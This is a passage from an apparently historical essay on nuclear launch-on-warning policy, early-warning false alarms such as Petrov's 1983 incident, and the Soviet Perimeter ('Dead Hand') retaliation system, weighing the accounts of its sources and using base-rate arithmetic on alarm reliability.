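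The command procedure allowed for this handicap. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories:

1. **Peacetime.** The launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. **Alarm.** The early-warning system reports an attack and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Lower command centres probably check the report before it reaches the General Staff, though a massive alarm may go up automatically and the checks may follow.
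3. **Conference.** The duty officer at the General Staff calls the leaders together over a secure network named Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. **Preliminary command.** If they agree, they use their portable terminals, the Cheget "suitcases", to send an order that connects the launch system. Missiles can now receive a launch order, but nobody has given one.
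5. **Waiting.** The General Staff looks for positive confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. **Launch order.** Once confirmation arrives, the leaders may order retaliation. They may also decline to, and might well have done so after a single explosion that looked accidental.

The preliminary command let leaders react quickly without firing anything. They could send it on doubtful evidence because it did not commit them to a launch if the warning proved false. For that reason, Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not very high. The command also gave a reserve command post permission to order the launch if the leadership had been lost, an arrangement that involved the Perimeter system. Leaders apparently could not skip the preliminary command, and the general secretary almost certainly could not send it alone. Exactly who had to be on the call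 is still uncertain.

### Would Moscow have waited?

Khromov maintained that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. The minutes between the alarm and the first impact were for reaching a decision and preparing the forces, and the launch order could go out only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig agrees. Planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack instead. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and the Soviet Union could retaliate against a fairly small set of targets without every missile surviving. In the early 1980s it added the option of launching during an attack. Engineers hardened whole missiles, including the electronics, so that they could take off after neighbouring silos had been hit and fly through the debris of nuclear explosions. By Khromov's account, this cost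 as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier. A state that planned to launch before the first impact would have had much less need for such missiles.

Varfolomei Korobushin, whose timetable appears in the first section, gave a different account in the interview record published by Hines and colleagues. He said that the main objective was a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed his service had achieved it. His timetable includes no wait for an explosion. He called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, the term that Khromov reserved for a launch after warheads had landed. He dated the capability to the mid-1970s, several years before Khromov's hardening programme.

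Other testimony supports Korobushin. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait, and that each would "simply empty out its silos". The chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said much the same in 1970. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy once the warning systems had improved. But Arbatov and Semenov were talking to Americans, and they had a strong reason to convince them that a first strike would hit empty silos. When they spoke, the Soviet Union had not yet started to develop its warning satellites.

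One technical detail suggests that the Soviet Union did not intend to fire on warning. Podvig told the National Security Archive, partly on the basis of a Soviet official's papers, that Soviet missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause after the explosion followed by a 60-second launch cycle. The 60 seconds match Korobushin's figure. The pause makes sense only for missiles that might have to launch under attack. The fast communications Korobushin described do not prove an intention to fire on warning either, because warheads do not all land at once, and an order sent after the first explosion would still have to reach the missiles before the other warheads did.

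The two accounts are largely compatible, apart from their dates, if Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do and Khromov the procedure leaders were supposed to follow when using it. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone, but thinks this would have been extremely risky. In 2006 he went further, writing that Russia did seem to have the option in a crisis, when its forces would already be at higher readiness and its leaders in protected command posts. Khromov and Podvig are not independent witnesses, since much of what Podvig knows about Soviet forces came from his conversations with Khromov. Still, the hardening programme and the preliminary command are easier to explain if Moscow expected to wait. In Korobushin's account, too, the launch in normal operation followed a decision by the leadership.

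### What Russia has said since

Russian statements have moved towards launch on warning. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, described the practice in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015). Satellites can detect where missiles have taken off and how many there are, but leaders decide only after radars have shown where the warheads are heading. They may then order a launch before any warheads land. Dvorkin thought that no sensible leader would fire after a report of one or a few missiles, but he did not trust anyone to judge a report of a massive attack within minutes during a crisis. He urged the Russian and American presidents to give up launch on warning. He conceded that neither country could check that the other had done so, but argued that neither would lose any deterrent, because both had forces that were sure to survive. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin made remarks that the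 National Security Archive's editors read as strong evidence that Russia had adopted the posture.

The official doctrine followed in 2020. It reserves Russia's right to use nuclear weapons in several circumstances, including the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking" Russia or its allies. An amended version of November 2024 refers to reliable data on the "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which covers aircraft as well as ballistic missiles. Both passages allow a launch on sensor data alone.

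The two texts do not show that Russia has changed its procedure, since leaders who have the right to fire on warning can still choose not to. Podvig, who quotes both, suggests that the wording may serve to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, a purpose that the American option also had for Harold Brown and in Reagan's directive. The radars still stand close to their targets, and the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still apply, so he expects that the basic sequence of commands is still in place.

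## Computers that warn and people who decide

Leaders who might launch on warning need an attack report they can believe within minutes. Both superpowers automated these reports from the 1960s onwards, but people still decided what the reports meant. The false alarms of the following decades show how the computers and people worked together.

### From heat and echoes to an attack report

When an American satellite detects the infrared glow of a rocket engine, computers compare it with the glow of Soviet missiles from earlier launches. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A less sensitive detector might miss a launch, so they accept that a system meant to catch every launch will regularly produce doubtful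 detections.

Radar picks up echoes from solid objects, so it can follow a missile after the engine has burnt out, but it also picks up echoes from objects that aren't missiles. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland produced an attack report from echoes off the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In October 1979 a coastal radar detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the critic of launch under attack, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he later told his superior the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

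American procedure requires two kinds of sensor to agree because they make different mistakes. Radar can mistake the moon for a missile attack, but infrared satellites would detect no rocket plume. The satellites can mistake a hot patch of ground for a launch, but radar would detect nothing flying towards the United States.

By 1980 most of the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. Its computers used the data to count attacking missiles and sent the count to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also fed all four posts directly, so officers could compare NORAD's count with the sensor data.

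If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers held a missile display conference. They held 78 of these on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, besides 3,703 routine ones. A more serious alarm led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. There were four of those in the two years. The last level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep judging whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it. Everyone they asked agreed, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

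Soviet satellites detected missiles against the dark background of space. They covered launch sites on American territory but could not detect launches from submarines, and Soviet radar coverage had gaps to the north and north-west. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the designers accepted these limits because they wanted to detect a massive attack, which was unlikely to avoid every sensor. A computer assessed the satellite data automatically, but officers could also view the sensor images directly.

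### The Bomb Alarm System

In the early 1960s the United States also built a network that detected nuclear explosions rather than missiles. Western Union, the telegraph company, put sensors on buildings and telephone poles around cities and bases. Their photocells reacted only to the flash of a nuclear explosion, not to lightning or sunlight, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*. According to NORAD's history, the system began operating on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the warning radars in Greenland and Alaska.

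The bomb alarm sensors stood in triangles, far enough apart for two to survive a bomb that destroyed the third. Each sent a steady tone along a rented telephone or telegraph line. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes how a flash changed the tone and turned a light on the commanders' maps from green to red. The system gave leaders the confirmation needed for launch under attack.

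The Air Force gave up the bomb alarm network in 1967, as satellites and better communications arrived. Three years later, a panel reviewing the Defense Department warned that "it is possible that no President could be sure" that an attack was in progress unless he already had confirmation of nuclear explosions, which the bomb alarms had been meant to provide. The National Security Archive quotes this warning as a comment on the weaknesses of the command system.

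### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack from a test had entered the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident to Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff did not at first recognise the attack as false and started the alert procedure. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data were inconsistent, and NORAD's staff noticed soon afterwards. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

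By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that the bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is closer to the event and more detailed, though he had good reason to reassure Carter. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

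The best-known story about the alarm comes from Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, who recalled the account of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. By this account, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He believed the warning, was convinced that the country had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts this in November 1979, while Kimball puts it in June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit the November one. Gates may have combined the two incidents.

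On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. Officers rang NORAD, which had detected none. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required it at any indication of attack. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, after which the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

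All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew the data were wrong, but one airborne command post in the Pacific still took off.

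Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that packed NORAD's results into messages. NORAD checked its lines by continually sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

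Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented anything irrevocable. GAO, Congress's auditing office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because bomber crews had started their engines in response to a broken chip, but that was still a long way from war. The senators also asked whether controllers who were so good at spotting stray data could have recognised a real attack that began while that data was coming in.

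On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. The satellite system had entered service only nine months before. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the picture from the sensors showed no missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. By his own account, he also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start one with a handful of missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. This account follows Podvig's reconstruction, which does not include how long Petrov took. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

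Podvig thinks the standard account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger, though the account has some support. An alarm of that grade could have set off the launch sequence, relations with Washington were extremely tense, and the military took the event seriously enough to set up a high-level commission. But the alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically and reached the General Staff, where alarms arrived fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat it as real, and thinks they would probably have rejected it without Petrov. At most, they could have sent the preliminary command, which does not itself launch missiles.

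Podvig's reading better fits what is known of the procedure. Petrov still mattered under this reading, because the General Staff based its judgment partly on his report. A preliminary command would also have been a dangerous mistake that autumn, because it would have removed one of the barriers to a launch.

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a rocket rising from northern Norway towards the Pole, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. It was a research rocket, larger than any launched from that site before. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone switched on the briefcases, and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin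 how his worked the day after the incident. It is unclear who dismissed the alarm or how quickly. No account describes the leadership sending the preliminary command.

A less famous Soviet alarm gives a better idea of the timing. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran his equipment in training mode to show it to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a report of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

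Whether a machine would have fired during these alarms, when people held back, depends on its inputs and its rules. A program reading NORAD's display in November 1979 would have found an attack. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars, with instructions to wait for both, would have found none. A rule against answering a handful of missiles would have prevented a launch in 1983 and 1995. But somebody has to think of such rules first, and people were checking the warnings before any written rule told them to. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command's standing instruction was to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Only afterwards did its officers have orders to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions. Before then, NORAD also had no screen showing what it was sending to others.

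All of this evidence comes from false alarms, because no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been real. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centres, only one obeyed. The others correctly recognised a mistake, but the incident does not show how they would have responded to a genuine order, which would matter to a planner worried about retaliation.

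### How rarely an alarm is true

The sensors' error rates supported the officers who disbelieved their screens. Lynn's (1969) *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* gave Henry Kissinger error rates to use against supporters of launch on warning. Half the first reports from over-the-horizon radars were false, and a tenth were still false after ten more minutes of processing. The big early-warning radars produced 40 to 50 false reports a year. The new satellite "may produce one false alarm per year". The satellite figure was a forecast, but Lynn had no motive to understate it because he was arguing that the sensors were untrustworthy.

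One false alarm a year sounds excellent. To see what it means, assume that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand and that the satellite never misses one. Nobody knows the true chance, and this figure is only for illustration. The probability that an alarm is real is then

attack rate ÷ (attack rate + false-alarm rate) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001

Over a thousand years, a warning satellite would give about a thousand false alarms and one warning of a real attack. A system that launched missiles automatically on the satellite's warning alone would almost certainly start a war by mistake long before it responded to an attack.

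Adding even a rather poor radar, with 45 false reports a year, makes the warning far more reliable. In this example, a radar report confirms a satellite alarm only if it falls within a particular ten-minute period after the alarm. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the chance of a false confirmation is 45 × 10 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or about one in 1,170. False alarms on both sensors then happen less than once in a thousand years, and an alarm on both is slightly more likely to be real than false.

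The improvement depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. Suppose instead that one false satellite alarm in a hundred has a cause that also produces a matching radar report. The table shows the results over a thousand years, assuming that both sensors detect every real attack.

| What raises the alarm | False alarms | Real attacks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
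| Satellite and radar, independent errors | 0.9 | 1 | 54% |
| Satellite and radar, 1 in 100 errors shared | 11 | 1 | 8% |
| Satellite and radar, 1 in 10 errors shared | 101 | 1 | 1% |

A better radar would hardly help with shared errors. Even if it produced no errors of its own, the 8 percent in the third row would rise only to 9 percent.

Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft and missile manufacturer, once called the probability of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive remarks that later analysts were less certain, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show why. The errors arose in computers and communications that handled data from many sensors, so officers who had seen only NORAD's output could have taken it for matching warnings from satellites and radars. Sensors can also correctly agree that a missile has been launched without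 showing whether it is a threat. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training, and the projected impact area of one was unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a week of crisis when the chance of attack was one in a hundred, an alarm from the satellite alone would be real about one time in three. Petrov made a rough version of this calculation when he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely. Someone who thought the Americans were about to strike would have judged the same alarm more likely to be real.

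### RYAN, a computer model of the danger

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to estimate the danger of a surprise nuclear missile attack. It named the model VRYAN, or RYAN, from the Russian words for such an attack. The fullest description comes from a secret 1990 report by PFIAB, a board that advised the American president on intelligence. The model held some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen from factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date.

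The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and wanted 70 for a margin of safety. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military were to tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the party's ruling body, reportedly received updates once a month. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

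RYAN calculated a ratio of power, not the probability of an attack, and it did not detect anything in flight. The KGB's analysts linked that ratio to an attack by assuming that the United States might be inclined to strike if it had decisive superiority. Putting 40,000 numbers through a computer could not test that assumption, but may have made it look like a finding. PFIAB suspected that the method appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

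The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. It found no sign that the model was connected to military operational plans or that any contingency plan was based on its results. RYAN was also the name of a wider intelligence operation, in which officers abroad looked for signs of a coming attack. The CIA (1997) studied that operation and judged that the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda. Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. If the fear was genuine, RYAN was dangerous because it made the next false alarm easier to believe.

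### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to trust it over better evidence. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are the standard military example.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group had a better-calibrated view of AI and was less prone to the bias. The study concludes that training can reduce automation bias, which is encouraging because earlier work on crisis decisions often treated such biases as innate. But training helps only the people who receive it, and a politician makes the final decision on a launch. The study also notes that senior commanders can create risks by adopting a flawed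 system, even if the operators beneath them show no bias.

The officers in the false alarms distrusted the warnings partly because the equipment was bad. Podvig writes that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. Better equipment could weaken that skepticism. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American work on software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks, and Pentagon plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Operators still interpret the results. Fewer false tracks would be useful, but a program that combines all the sensors can also make a single error look like agreement among them.

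Suppose such improvements cut false satellite alarms from one a year to one a century. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of attack, ten alarms in eleven would still be false. Most officers would serve a career without seeing an alarm, so they would have little reason from experience to doubt the first one.

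## Perimeter: the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

Soviet procedure required leaders to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so they did not have to trust their sensors. But the first explosions might kill them, and engineers built Perimeter so that the order could still go out. Most people in the West know it as the Dead Hand, a machine that would have fired the Soviet arsenal after everyone in charge was dead. Much of that description is accurate, but witnesses disagree about whether someone in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch.

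### The fear behind it

Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them in minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page about David Hoffman's book. Varfolomei Korobushin, the missile general whose timetable appears in the first section, told interviewers for Hines and colleagues that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first.

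Vitaly Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, sat in on the interview and brought up the Pershing II, an American missile stationed in Europe. It could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he reasoned that its only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow. Published accounts of Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of 1980 also suggested that American forces would attack the Soviet leadership and its command posts early in a war.

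Korobushin said that his side had developed a system for ordering launches in 1977, so neither the directive nor the Pershings, which arrived only in late 1983, can have started the project. The earlier decision to ride out an attack is a more likely origin. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that political leaders began to insist in the late 1960s on being able to retaliate after a strike. The improvements that followed included harder silos and command rockets, since retaliating after an attack requires both missiles and a launch order that can survive it.

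Brezhnev's health may also have mattered. According to the same interviews, he became almost completely inactive after a massive stroke in January 1976. A leader in that condition might fail to give an order even if no missile hit him, although none of the witnesses offered this as a reason for Perimeter.

### From activation to launch

The command rockets carried radio transmitters. If an attack had cut the cables and destroyed the headquarters between Moscow and the missile fields, a rocket flying overhead could send the launch order straight to the missile silos. Korobushin said the command rockets' own silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for those of the other land-based missiles.

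A reserve command post would launch the rockets, and it needed sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and blast pressure. Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic version, listed seismic shock, light and radiation. Korobushin spoke of a combination of signals, whereas a description that Burr and Savranskaya quote from the study joins them with "or". The difference matters because an earthquake could set off a system that needs only one signal, but not one that also needs light and radiation.

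Most accounts agree on this order of events:

1. In ordinary times the system is off.
2. In a crisis the leaders activate it. Podvig identifies this step with the preliminary command described earlier.
3. The reserve post establishes that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
4. It establishes that it has lost contact with both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff. Until then the decision belongs to them.
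5. The launch order goes out from the reserve post.
6. The command rockets take off and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles.
7. Those missiles launch, if necessary without any action by their crews.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave the first detailed public account of Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and American officials who confirmed key points. By Blair's account, the General Staff activated a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station could then put together a complete launch order and send it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly for half an hour on paths that crossed all the missile fields.

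He also reconstructed a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward the Kamchatka peninsula. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) also puts the two launches about forty minutes apart. Neither writer explains why the gap was longer than the half-hour Blair gives for a command rocket's flight.

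Most histories say that Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985, two months after a test showed that a rocket could relay a launch order. Relaying the order was the difficult part of the engineering. The test did not show whether the system needed an officer to release the order, because the radio message would be the same if a circuit released it.

### Did a person take the last step?

In December 1992, Korobushin said that Russia had a system in place "right now" that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and command centres. He said the sensors would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set the system off by accident, Korobushin replied that it was not on and was to be activated only during a crisis.

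Nine months later the same interviewer, John Hines, asked Surikov, who had been deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute until 1992, about the Dead Hand. Surikov's team had designed a system in which sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The head of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, a post he took up in September 1984. Surikov said that nobody ever built the trigger. He also said, according to Hines and colleagues, that Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that it existed.

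A third officer, General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya report that several of those interviewed nevertheless believed the trigger was in service, for use only in a crisis. Of the four men they cite on the question, Danilevich and Surikov denied that it was in service, which leaves Korobushin and apparently Kataev as the ones who believed it was.

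Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the command system of the missile forces, described a different last step, in which the machinery checked the conditions and then left the decision to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. Field similarly describes three officers deep underground who were to launch the command rockets. Blair also put a small team in the bunker, but he wrote that it only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic.

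These accounts cannot all be right, and the conflict between Korobushin and Surikov is the hardest to explain. If Korobushin advised against the trigger, he must have known that it was missing. He may have been describing the design instead of the finished system, or the summary, which an interviewer's colleague wrote from notes, may have omitted a qualification. He also had a motive to exaggerate, since he brought up the Dead Hand to tell an American that Carter's directive on attacking Soviet leaders "would have been futile". Surikov's account is less flattering to him, because in it a superior rejects his work. But he learned of the decision as a subordinate, and the word "evidently" in the record suggests that he or Hines was partly guessing.

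A document from the time is better evidence than either man's memory. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quotes a 1985 Central Committee paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. He would hardly have written this if the country had just put such a system into service. Kataev apparently worked in the same department, which makes his belief in the trigger harder to credit.

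Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the automatic mode never had enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would therefore have had to assess the situation before a launch, even if Moscow had been destroyed. The documents support this, as do Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich, and it is the best reading of the evidence. However, a paper from 1985 can't rule out a later change, and most of the archive is still closed.

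Perimeter may have gained its reputation through a misunderstanding. Individual missiles could launch without any action by their local crews, and Podvig thinks Blair confused this with an automatic decision to retaliate. Under Perimeter, people in one bunker gave the order and machines carried it out everywhere else, the reverse of the launch described in the first section, where a machine gives the order and crews still turn the keys. Perimeter reduced the number of people involved in a launch from hundreds of officers, each of whom might have refused, to a handful.

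None of the sources shows how much freedom the crew had, and Podvig says it is unknown. If their instructions were to fire once three lights had come on, they would have been part of the mechanism, and Blair's description would be fair. If they could consider whether the explosions looked like a war or an accident, and hold back, they had real authority. The record contains no exercise in which a crew faced an ambiguous case, and no account of a crew that refused to fire.

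Perimeter belongs with conditional automation on the scale from the second section. It also resembles predelegation, because leaders would have given a few officers launch authority in advance, and sensors would have determined when that authority took effect. If Korobushin was right about the trigger, Perimeter would have become fully automatic only after someone switched it on, and switching it on would have been the last human decision.

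### Whether it let leaders wait

Some specialists argue that Perimeter made false alarms less dangerous. A leader who expects to die in ten minutes, and believes that no one could retaliate after his death, has a strong reason to fire on a doubtful warning. If he knows that others can retaliate without him, he can activate the system and wait to see whether any warheads land. Yarynich defended Perimeter on these grounds. Podvig, drawing on Khromov's notes, writes on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the arrangement took "quite a bit of pressure" off the people making the decision.

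The rest of the Soviet system fits this argument. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Some leaders also wanted to avoid launching on warning. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, forbade officials even to discuss it, according to witnesses cited by Burr and Savranskaya.

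There is much less evidence that Perimeter ever changed what a leader did. Petrov's false alarm came in September 1983, more than a year before the system entered service, so it cannot be counted as a success for Perimeter. The system existed when the Norwegian rocket set off an alarm in 1995, but no account describes anyone activating it or being reassured by it. No Soviet leader is on record as saying that Perimeter made him feel he could wait.

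Surikov's interview also casts doubt on the argument, because he said that truly knowledgeable leaders did not trust Soviet missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively, so the basic posture was to strike first in a crisis. Khromov and most other witnesses on Soviet strategy contradict him. But if even some leaders felt that way, a backup that depended on the same missiles would not have reassured them much. Perimeter could protect the launch order but not the silos, so a leader who waited still had to accept losing whatever the first warheads destroyed.

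The system also changed how a mistaken launch could happen. It would no longer take an error by a leader once the system was activated, but it would take a nuclear explosion, a loss of contact, and a mistaken judgement in the bunker. The first two can have the same cause, like the shared sensor errors in the previous section, so they are not independent safeguards. A single warhead that exploded by accident near Moscow could produce a flash, a shock and radiation, and also cut off contact with the General Staff. With the automatic trigger, a system activated in a crisis might have responded to that one explosion by launching every remaining weapon, whereas an officer might at least have questioned whether a single explosion was an attack.

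Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly rose in a crisis. He was right about crises, because the system was switched on only then. Perimeter reduced the danger if a leader would otherwise have launched missiles in response to a radar report, but added to it if he would have waited anyway.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time, and the title character points out that such a machine is useless if it is secret. The real Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter either. Western satellites observed the November 1984 test, but according to Smith it attracted little interest and people soon forgot it. Blair's article appeared in October 1993, almost nine years after the system entered service and nearly two years after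 the Soviet Union dissolved.

Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who did not know it existed. If he believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, he would have learned otherwise only after attacking. The objection is therefore sound with respect to deterring a decapitation strike. Belyakov recognized this problem, and his proposal for a fully automated system included, in brackets, the words "with a notification to the adversary". According to Podvig, the idea discussed in the 1980s was to switch the system on during a threatening period and warn the other side that it was on.

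A reserve channel for launch orders is useful even if the enemy knows nothing about it, so the objection holds only if the Soviet Union built Perimeter mainly to frighten Washington. The channel ensures that retaliation happens, and it may calm the leaders who know that it exists. Secrecy also protects it, because an attacker who knew about a few command rockets and one reserve post would target them first. He could not do that with thousands of scattered missiles.

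It is also unclear whether an announcement would have worked. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain to the United States how its command system delayed the launch decision and guarded against decapitation. Americans were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. They might also have doubted a description of Perimeter, or taken it as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

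Perimeter's secrecy is easier to understand if the Soviet leadership wanted a way to get a launch order through and had little interest in giving up the decision. Much of the value of a fully automatic trigger lies in deterring adversaries, who must know about it to be deterred. Yet the leadership kept quiet about what it built and did not adopt the version that included an announcement.

### The bunker in the Urals

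In September 2026 several newspapers reported that Russia had brought the Dead Hand back. The reports came from a joint investigation of Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that contains a command centre. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on millions of military procurement documents. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Esina, 2026) summarised the findings in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Large quantities of building materials had gone to the site, which the military calls Object 1335, between 2018 and 2024. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control specialist, told the reporters that the equipment controlling Perimeter was there. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian military lecturer, linked the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

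The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) carried Podvig's objection to the headline two days after the story broke. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig wrote that Russia could not reactivate the system because it had never deactivated it. He accepted that a significant upgrade of the mountain had recently finished, but saw nothing to suggest that the principles of Russian command and control had changed. He did not take the building work as a sign of paranoia, since any nuclear force needs a command system that can survive an attack.

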